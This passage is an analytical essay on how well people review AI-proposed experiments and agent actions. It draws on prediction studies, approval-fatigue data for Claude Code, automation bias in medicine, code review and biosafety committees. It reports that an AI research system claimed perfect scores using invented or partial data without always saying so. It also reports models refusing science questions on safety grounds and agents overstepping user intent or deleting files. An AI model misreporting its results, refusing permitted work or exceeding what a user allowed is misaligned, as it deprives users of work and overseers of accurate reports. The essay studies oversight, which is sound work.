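In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), experts reviewing AI-designed social science experiments recommended pursuing the idea in 76% of their assessments, with an average confidence of 4.32 out of 5. This confidence is weak support for the ratings, although the paper treats it as support. The Stanford reviewers were also fairly confident in 2024 (3.7 out of 5), and their scores were of little use in predicting how the ideas would turn out.

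### Experts against models at predicting results

Experts who choose which proposals to run, as the chemists at Molecule.one did, are partly predicting what will work. Predictions are easier to test than opinions about quality, because they can be checked against the results of the experiment.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave 25 NLP experts 45 pairs of research ideas and asked which idea in each pair had performed better on standard tests. Five experts judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9%, which is no better than chance. Using only the best-performing expert on each topic raised accuracy to 60.0%, but this overstates the experts' ability because they were picked after the answers were known.

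The experts agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance. Each expert's answer matched the majority 75% of the time, while five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time. The experts also often chose the worse idea when it was the more mathematically complicated one. A long equation in an AI proposal could presumably mislead reviewers in the same way.

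Wen and colleagues then trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for searching the literature. It got 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs right, only seven pairs more than the experts' vote, and 77% of a full set of 1,585. General-purpose models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance. The trained system also got 21 of 33 comparisons right on unpublished projects from the Stanford research, but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

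The results are similar in sciences that involve physical experiments. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested scientists and 15 models on 405 questions about recently published experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Each question described the set-up and asked what happened, and the scientists answered questions in their own subfields. The scientists got about 20% right and the models between 14% and 26%. Most questions asked for a number or an explanation, which are harder to guess than multiple-choice answers, but these scores are still far too low for deciding which experiments to skip.

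The scientists' one clear advantage over the models was knowing when they could predict a result. They rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Their accuracy was about 5% where they thought prediction was impossible and about 80% where they thought it very feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. The scientists' ratings also separated the questions that models tended to get right from the ones they got wrong. If the scientists had rated every question at one of the two extremes, an average accuracy of 20% for them would mean that only one result in five was predictable.

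A reviewer who answers "I can't tell without running it" gives useful information that a form with only "approve" and "reject" can't record. That uncertainty may be a reason to approve, because an experiment whose result everyone can predict usually teaches very little. A good reviewer can see that either outcome would settle a question without knowing which will occur. Tests of how well experts forecast results therefore measure only part of a reviewer's job, but they still undermine the idea that an experienced scientist can tell which of several plausible plans will work.

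The models in both studies have since had several successors. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) tests newer ones on 116 tasks and reveals the outcome only after the model has committed to a prediction. Two of the newest, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, ended most of their runs by refusing on safety grounds, mainly in chemistry, biology and medicine. A laboratory using them to screen proposals in those fields might get the same refusals.

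### When the model designs better experiments than the reviewer

In computing research, the best models can now outperform specialists at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight machine-learning problems. The person or model described each experiment, and a separate AI agent programmed and ran it, so coding skill had little effect on the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end AI chip. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, meaning it reached the same score in less than half the computing time. This estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37.

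The problems suited the models because a quick and reliable score showed whether each experiment had helped. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. With so few problems, that drop could be chance.

Reviewing experiments is a different skill from designing them, and people can often find a fault in a plan they could not have written. Jaffe and Sherburn report that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, whereas the strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied between repeats of the same experiment and later ignored improvements smaller than that. The model also packed several training runs into one experiment, while people typically changed one thing at a time. A reviewer can check whether a plan includes repeats and whether it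 changes several things at once without having to predict the result or think of a better experiment.

Seth Donoughe, who led the AI group at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, expects the problem to grow. Donoughe's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* argues that once AI systems outperform the best scientists, those scientists can no longer supply the correct answers for testing them. Testing the systems on predictions about new experiments avoids this, because the experiments provide the answers. But that does not work for a new theory or research direction, whose value may take years to become clear. Donoughe also reports that scientists tend to overestimate both their abilities and how much they agree with one another. This is harder to reconcile with SciPredict, where experts were good at knowing which results in their own subfield were predictable, although that is a much narrower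 skill.

### What the reviewer can see

Even a very good reviewer can miss a flaw that does not appear in the document. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two AI systems that carry out computing research from idea to finished paper. In one test they deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the data used for the final evaluation, so that no honest method should have scored much above 80% or 70%. One system, The AI Scientist v2, still reported a perfect score in three of its 20 runs. It had used only part of the data or invented its own, and its papers did not always mention this.

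Luo and colleagues then measured how much more a checker could find with access to the work behind a paper. They collected 200 examples for each of four flaws, half of them flawed. A language model judged each example twice, first with only the paper, then also with the program code and the logs, which record each step the system took.

| Flaw | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
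|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of test problems | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used during training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Picking whichever run did best on the test data | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the checker flagged 47% of flawed work and 44% of sound work, so it could barely tell them apart. When it also had logs and code, it flagged 78% of flawed work and 30% of sound work. That is a big improvement, but not enough for a laboratory where flaws are rare. If 20 of 1,000 proposals were flawed, a reviewer with those rates would stop about 16 of the flawed proposals and 294 of the sound ones.

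The checker was software, so these numbers do not measure how well people would do. The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit of logs and code. Luo and colleagues planted some flaws because they occurred too rarely otherwise. For leaked test data, they describe changing the code and logs but not the paper, so a checker given only the paper would have had nothing to find.

Someone reviewing a proposal has no results or logs of the run, but an AI system can provide more than a summary, including its code, the exact quantities, earlier failed attempts and the alternatives it rejected. At Ginkgo, the faulty unit conversion was in GPT-5's code, and the missing ingredients were obvious in the file that the code produced. But all this takes much longer to read, and a reviewer with half an hour per proposal may have to choose between understanding the idea and checking the details that could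 ruin it.

### Signing off on results at the A-Lab

Reviewers of finished experiments have the most evidence to judge from, and they still make mistakes. The best-known example in autonomous science is the A-Lab's 2023 paper on new materials, which the lab's scientists corrected after outside criticism, according to Scientific American.

The scientists who wrote the paper and the referees who reviewed it for *Nature* had accepted the claims before Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop found the errors. Palgrave and Schoop had relevant expertise, but so presumably did many of the people who missed the errors. Palgrave and Schoop were looking for mistakes in someone else's work, much like the experts whom Gupta and Pruthi told to expect plagiarism.

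A reviewer reading the recipes beforehand could have judged whether a mixture was safe to heat and whether its target was worth making, but could not have predicted what would come out of the furnace. A thorough reviewer might still have asked how the laboratory planned to tell a new material from a known one, and whether an X-ray scan of the product interpreted by software was enough. A reviewer can answer those questions from the plan without predicting the result.

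Outsiders could find the errors only after the A-Lab's scientists published their data. If the software misidentifies a product and the staff accept its answer, the laboratory can base many more experiments on that mistake before outsiders see the data.

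## Does a reviewer's attention last?

A reviewer who can spot a flaw still has to read closely enough to find it, on the hundredth proposal as well as the first. No laboratory seems to have measured whether reviewers of AI-proposed experiments keep reading that closely. The best evidence comes from studies of people who approve an AI agent's actions on a computer, doctors who work with AI advice, and programmers who review code. These studies cover periods from a few minutes to more than two years, and their findings conflict in places.

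### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic sells Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user's permission before running a command. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most subscribers, in which a classifier, a language model that looks for dangerous actions, decides whether a command runs instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the two.

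A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command was only text on the screen, so approving it did no harm.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of them stopped, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

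| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The second row is relevant to proposals to have a person double-check the software. The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped six of those, about 5%. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

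Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue so far. But fatigue explains little of the overall result. If all testers had done as well as those who saw the dangerous command early, they would have stopped about 17% overall instead of 13.6%.

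Some of the decline may not be fatigue. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start.

Anthropic has published hit rates from this experiment but no false alarm rates, for either the testers or the classifier. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. The same account calls the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully.

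Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the tool and says that auto mode users finish more work. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is too big for a small bias to explain. But the choice of testers and commands could have had a large effect, and the classifier is built to catch clearly dangerous commands.

The company's data from real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

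### Why users reject more plans than commands

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click through by reflex, but the rate alone cannot show this, because most commands are probably harmless. Better evidence is that users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off, which avoids the prompts altogether.

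People may read plans more carefully than commands, but the 39% figure is not enough to show this, because a user can reject a sound plan for many reasons, such as preferring another method, wanting a smaller change or having forgotten to mention a requirement. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about these decisions. They recommend that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and refusing an entire approach. They also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what the user wants.

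A reviewer who rejected plans purely on taste and never noticed an error could produce the same 39%. Measuring how well reviewers catch flawed plans would require planting some, as the vendor did with commands.

The figure does show that people who approve nearly every command will still say no to an AI system when asked a different kind of question. This matters for laboratories because a proposed experiment is usually more like a plan than a command. Molecule.one's chemists, for example, read whole research ideas and chose four. But a person asked to approve each of the 128 plates in Ginkgo's last round would have been in a position more like the testers'.

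### How far the result carries over to experiments

The testers were not working on their own projects, and nothing they cared about would break if they approved a bad command. A scientist whose cell line or instrument time is at stake has more reason to check. But flaws in experiments can be harder to spot. The testers could have recognised the danger by reading one line, whereas the unit conversion error at Ginkgo was in a piece of code. Laboratory reviewers may therefore check more often than the testers did but miss more of the flaws in what they read.

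The pace also differs, since a programmer can see 50 prompts in one coding session, while a scientist might take weeks to review 50 proposals and would rest in between. The fall from 17% to 5% is a reason to worry about approving a long queue in one sitting, but it is weak evidence on whether someone who reads two proposals a day will be careless by next year.

Sometimes close attention would not help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of weaknesses that would let them do so. One example is a request to build a program that includes a malicious component. The user sees an ordinary build command, with no sign on the screen that it will also read their private login key. In another case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~", but on many systems that symbol stands for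 the user's home folder, so the command erased the whole folder. A laboratory reviewer who sees only a list of volumes has a similar problem if the machines add something the list leaves out, as they did with the buffer on one of Ginkgo's plates.

Reviewers did much better in an experiment with short sessions, plain descriptions and many bad actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who reviewed each action individually stopped 59.6% of those seven and only about 6% of the actions that the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

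Most of what they missed was mild. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful. Excluding that call, they stopped 68% of the unrequested actions. The task was also easier than the coding study's in one important way, because more than a third of the actions were bad.

Another of Yan's groups answered fewer prompts but was not more careful. These 35 people first wrote general rules, such as never allowing the assistant to delete anything or always having it ask. They mostly chose "ask", and received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but they stopped only 40% of the unrequested actions. Yan did not assign everyone in this group at random, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the result counts against the idea that people use the attention they save on one request to examine the next.

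### Automation bias and rare flaws

Psychologists have studied this kind of failure for decades, mostly in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals. The standard review, by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), covers studies from aviation, medicine and the military on automation bias and a related problem called complacency, which is checking an automated system less than it needs. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained both by how people divide limited attention. An operator with several tasks looks less at the one that seems to be running well on its own.

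*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring people's tendency to become complacent, cites studies that found complacency in experts as well as novices, especially when they worked with highly reliable systems. In one of those studies, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are also less likely to catch a machine's errors when they are doing several tasks at once or are at the end of a shift.

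Two other effects, those of time and rarity, are easy to confuse. People become worse at noticing infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them, and *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which people could not maintain efficient attention for hours. Rarity can make people miss things even when they are fresh. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people doing visual searches missed a target more often if it seldom appeared.

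Missing more rare flaws is partly a sensible response to the odds. Let $p$ be the share of proposals that are flawed, $C_F$ the cost of stopping a sound one and $C_M$ the cost of missing a flawed one. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a reviewer should stop a proposal only if what they see is more likely in a flawed proposal than in a sound one by a factor of at least

$$\frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{C_F}{C_M}.$$

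If half the proposals are flawed and both mistakes are equally bad, the factor is 1, so any evidence of a flaw is enough to justify a query. At Ginkgo, where two of 480 plates had fundamental flaws, it would be 239. A plate that lacked the building blocks of nucleic acids would easily meet that standard, but one that merely looked odd would not. If missing a flaw were 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the factor would fall to about 2.4, and the reviewer should query the odd plate too. A reviewer who is used to harmless mistakes may therefore be applying the wrong standard when the laboratory moves on to something dangerous, even if they are paying full attention.

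Rarity may also be one reason the coding testers did so much worse than Yan's participants. The testers faced a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones, while Yan's participants had reason for suspicion several times in a few minutes. But the two studies differed in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show how much of the gap was due to rarity.

### Doctors with wrong advice

Doctors resemble laboratory reviewers more closely than the coding testers do, because they are specialists trained to make the judgment themselves. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate AI answers critically. Half could consult ordinary recommendations from ChatGPT, and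 the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

The doctors who were offered correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who were offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If it came entirely from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The doctors did not have to use the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

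Six cases in 75 minutes is a short queue, so approval fatigue is very unlikely to explain the result. People can defer to a machine from the first case. However, the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether doctors with unreliable advice did worse than they would have done alone.

Explanations may not solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper testing AI second opinions in medicine, describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when they came with visual explanations of the AI's reasoning.

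References can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer and its cited sources. When a doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%). Doctors did so in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

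The doctors themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so the AI's more plausible mistakes may have seemed better supported. Trusting the sources was reasonable on average, because the AI was right more often when it had good sources. Overall, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

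The doctors in this trial committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, so they could notice a disagreement. Reviewers of AI-proposed experiments usually lack this advantage because they have no plan of their own to compare with the AI's.

Specialists can also be hard to mislead. In a randomized trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung samples with and without AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 AI-assisted readings, or about one in 44. Adopting its wrong answer caused harm in 12 of those 120 readings, though in some of the other 108 the pathologist may have been wrong anyway. So rare errors do not always get past people who know the subject and can see the evidence for themselves.

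Doctors can also become more discriminating when they are shown where to look for errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT's help, and three of its answers again contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each answer, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The traffic light gave them new information about which answers to doubt, so the trial does not show that they could have kept up the same scrutiny without it.

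### Does the skill fade as well?

Doctors and reviewers may also do worse over the longer term because they lose the habit of looking for themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths that could turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors who had become used to this help worked without it.

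Researchers studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland, counting only procedures done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

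The fall was statistically significant, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and it remained after adjustment for factors such as patients' age and sex. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the season, the mix of patients or some other trend might explain the difference. The review found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill through AI.

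Other research on colonoscopy is more encouraging. An editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its findings "a reassuring signal". Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six doctors after their training and found that those who had learned with AI performed better in later colonoscopies than those who had learned without it. The sample is very small, but the result is the opposite of what we would expect if AI simply eroded skill. A system that points out what beginners have missed may teach them to find it themselves, as well as finding it for them.

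Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill they had built up over years. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, quotes Budzyń and colleagues as suggesting "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour", which would fit either explanation. The difference matters because breaking a habit might be quicker than regaining a lost skill.

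This is only indirect evidence for laboratories. Judging an experiment depends more on knowing how experiments go wrong than on the fast visual recognition needed to find growths on a video. The closest parallel would be scientists who stop designing experiments and only approve those proposed by AI.

### When a company doubled its output

The longest record of reviewers under pressure comes from a software company, and it does not show a simple decline. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Unlike the testers in Anthropic's study, these developers were reviewing real work on a product their employer depended on.

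The company reached its target after ten months. The total number of proposed changes rose even faster than output per person, to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
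| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The totals suggest that reviewers kept trying despite those lower percentages. If the number of changes tripled and the share with comments roughly halved, reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes than before. The typical reviewer's visible work held steady, at comments on about three changes a month, while the number of changes that each reviewer approved without comment doubled.

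The reviewers also did not approve AI's work more readily than their colleagues' work. He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month and adjusted for the size of the change. Changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others, took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion, and were no less likely to get a human review. This is evidence against strong automation bias in this company, although the AI-written changes may have been more complex in ways the researchers could not measure. Open-source projects seem to be different. In the GitHub data that Bodkin and colleagues examined, the share of changes with a human review was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written code.

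The most important result is that two measures of quality showed no sudden drop, even though human comments had become half as common and about nine times as many changes as before had no human review at all. The first measure was the share of work made up of reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, often because they caused trouble. If reviewers had begun to let many more bad changes through, that share should have grown, but it fell slightly. The second measure was what developers did after an AI-written change. They were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than with a new feature.

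This is a serious problem for the prediction that thinner review will quickly let through a flood of bad work. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human reviewers may have saved their comments for the changes that most needed them. Or most of the lost comments may have been about style and readability, in which case the old review stopped fewer serious errors than it seemed to. The data don't show which explanation is right, and the last one would also weaken the case for human review.

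Reverts are also a crude measure. They miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, and code that works but is hard to maintain. The total number of reverts per developer increased by an estimated 1.4 times, although changes of all kinds increased by more. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not fall suddenly, but they do not rule out slower damage. They also studied only one company, with an unlimited budget for AI tools and many new projects, which may have made the transition easier than elsewhere.

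The company dealt with the shortage of attention by letting more changes through without a written human comment, and the average time improved only for that reason. People did not review faster. Among changes with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours to complete before the rise in output, at least 114 hours at the peak, and still at least about 73 hours in 2026. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study based on a survey and interviews with developers, likewise found no support for the idea that AI review tools eliminate the difficulty of keeping up with AI-written code.

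A laboratory could copy this arrangement, with software reviewing most experiments and people commenting on a few. But it would have no ready equivalent of the revert rate for checking whether this worked.

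## What the record of research review committees shows

Committees were approving and refusing experiments long before AI systems began to propose them. In the United States, three kinds of committee conduct most of these reviews. Institutional review boards protect study participants, institutional animal care and use committees oversee the treatment of laboratory animals, and institutional biosafety committees review work with engineered genetic material. Biosafety committees have existed for about 50 years, and in that time outsiders have learned how such review fails and, in at least one case, how it recovers.

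Research review committees look mainly for harm. A biosafety committee, for example, asks whether a modified virus could escape or infect someone, and it can approve an experiment that would produce no new knowledge. The committees' record is therefore better evidence about how well people review safety than about how well they judge scientific merit.

### Biosafety committees and their missing minutes

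Since 1976, US scientists have generally needed a biosafety committee's approval before altering the DNA of a laboratory organism, if their institution takes money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. According to Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, the scientist in charge first assesses the risks and proposes a level of containment. The committee then independently assesses the risks, the laboratory, the protective equipment, the staff's training and the plan for spills. It must have at least five members, including two local people with no other tie to the institution.

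NIH's requirements are guidelines without the force of law, although NIH can demand changes or withdraw funding. According to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), the lack of legal force was deliberate. The scientists who laid the groundwork for the guidelines in 1975 wanted to govern themselves. When Senator Edward Kennedy proposed an independent commission to regulate genetic engineering, major scientific organisations rallied to defeat it.

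In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran a bioweapons watchdog group called the Sunshine Project, faxed 390 biosafety committees to ask for their minutes, which NIH required them to keep and to share on request. *Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny* (Field, 2005) reported the results. About four in five universities eventually replied, but only two-thirds of the public universities and 57% of the private ones produced minutes that included any review of an experiment. Only 45% of the biotechnology companies replied.

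Some of the explanations were odd. Tulane University's committee had worked by telephone and email until 2004. The biosafety officer at the University of Hawaii at Manoa sent minutes of two meetings and later admitted writing them from memory for Hammond. The Medical College of Wisconsin said its committee had reviewed 222 research plans in three and a half years, but it could offer only approval letters as evidence.

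Missing minutes don't prove that nobody read the plans. The Wisconsin committee may have read all 222 carefully and argued about them by email, but approval letters and approval rates can't show whether it did. NIH officials said that many universities had misunderstood broadly written guidelines, and Tulane and Rockefeller University began to hold committee meetings in person after NIH clarified the guidelines.

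Hammond's own recollections may also not be fully reliable. He told Undark that Utah State University's committee had not met for about ten years, "or maybe ever". But Field reports that the university sent minutes of a meeting in February 2004 and a list of projects the committee approved between 1998 and 2003. The university did not reply when Hammond asked for minutes going back to 2000.

The committees' own answers to surveys are better evidence that reviews were thin. Researchers surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. According to Undark's summary, many respondents were not training their members, and many were approving research without input from the full committee, both against NIH rules. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process for ensuring that the relevant experiments reached the committee. Committees that did not respond may well have been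 worse.

In a much smaller inquiry of its own, published in 2022, Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for minutes and for permission to attend a meeting. After six weeks, none had sent minutes. Four eventually sent minutes and invitations, and a fifth had its minutes ready to post after almost five months.

The three meetings that Undark observed were more reassuring. Members of one committee argued about which containment level suited a study of a virus used in gene therapy. At Columbia University, an outside community member raised a good question about whether a laboratory that wanted to study both SARS and MERS coronaviruses could keep the two from mingling. However, the meetings may not have been typical, because the committees had agreed to let a reporter watch, and a press officer and a member of the legal department sat in on one of them.

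### How Virginia Tech's committee recovered

Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist, joined Virginia Tech's biosafety committee in 2007. Soon after, NIH decided that the committee was not functioning properly and made its members re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Adelman told Undark that scientists there had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping".

Adelman later chaired the committee and described how it worked after that:

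- Adelman and the university's biosafety staff read each plan, which ran to 50 to 100 pages, and assigned it to members who knew the field.
- If nobody at Virginia Tech had experience with a pathogen or procedure, Adelman sent the plan to someone at another institution.
- The committee then met to discuss the scientist's experience, laboratory space and training, and whether the scientist could do the work safely.
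- Adelman told scientists when their plans fell short, including senior ones.

The changes addressed all three ways a reviewer can fail. Outside experts supplied knowledge that the committee lacked, assigned readers had to open each plan, and the chair was willing to refuse. Refusing was risky for Adelman, who was seeking tenure at the time and needed the approval of senior colleagues, and some of the conversations became confrontational. Adelman came to believe that these committees can work if they have a committed chair and strong support from the university.

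This account comes only from the person who ran the committee. Nobody seems to have published how many plans the committee changed or stopped before and after NIH stepped in, or what the members found when they re-evaluated the old approvals. Even so, it is a useful counterexample to the idea that a review that is a formality must remain one. But the committee appears to have reformed only after NIH noticed the problem, and an NIH official, Jessica Tucker, told Undark that the agency does not audit committees to check that they function.

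### Giving the same plan to different committees

In *Reliability of Protocol Reviews for Animal Research*, Plous and Herzog (2001) tested whether different committees reach the same decision on the same plan. They took 150 animal research plans that committees at 50 US universities and colleges had recently reviewed, and had a second committee review each one without knowing the first decision. The two committees agreed no more often than chance would predict, including on research that involved pain or the death of the animals.

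Some disagreement is reasonable, since the second committee did not know the scientists or the animal rooms, and committees may set different standards for the same risk. But agreement at the level of chance means that a scientist's result depended heavily on which committee read the plan. That agreement is lower than the 56% among the experts who reviewed AI and human research ideas for Si and colleagues, where chance was 50%. The disagreement doesn't show which committee was right, because nobody had established which plans were flawed.

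The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, removed that uncertainty by writing a bad plan itself. Kutz (2009) described the operation to a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*. GAO invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a gel called Adhesiabloc that surgeons would supposedly use in women after operations. The gel had made-up specifications and matched several of the government's examples of significant-risk devices. GAO then sent the plan to three commercial review boards.

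Coast IRB, in Colorado, unanimously approved the proposal. The minutes show that its members thought the gel was "probably very safe". GAO had told them, falsely, that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the gel for sale. The members did not check this, although a search of the FDA's online database would have found no such clearance.

The two boards that refused were Argus IRB, in Arizona, and Fox IRB, in Illinois, according to *Sting Operation Exposes Gaps in Oversight of Human Experiments* (2012). One asked for the results of previous animal tests mentioned in the plan. The other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. GAO's investigators lacked the expertise to answer all the boards' questions, so they withdrew. An employee of one board later called the plan "junk", and a member of the other said it was the riskiest thing they had ever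 seen at that board.

GAO's operation was a small planted-error test, in which reviewers receive a proposal that the testers know to be bad and will never carry out. Two of the three boards refused it. With so few boards, the true share that would have refused could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 99%. GAO had also picked these three partly because they asked for less paperwork than others. But the test showed that boards with the same duties could read the same plan and reach opposite conclusions about an obvious danger.

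ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* says that Coast had thought its members' professional credentials protected the system. "We were mistaken despite the best of intentions," the company admitted. The members may well have had enough expertise to reject the gel, but they accepted a false statement that they could have checked in minutes.

GAO also set up a fake review board, with invented officers, a mailbox instead of an office, and advertisements that promised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked this board to approve a new site for a trial that involved invasive surgery. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) accepted the board's registration. It also approved an assurance from the fake device company. An assurance is a written promise to follow the ethical rules, and it is a condition of federal funding.

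In *HHS also faulted in GAO investigation*, Jerry Menikoff of the HHS office in charge replied that a fictitious organisation would have found it very hard to pass the later steps and win federal money. That is probably true, but those steps would not have protected the patients in the surgical trial, because it was privately funded.

### Which failures AI proposals make worse

Four causes recur in these cases: committees lack expertise, they have too little time, they have conflicts of interest, and nobody checks their work. AI proposals affect these causes very differently.

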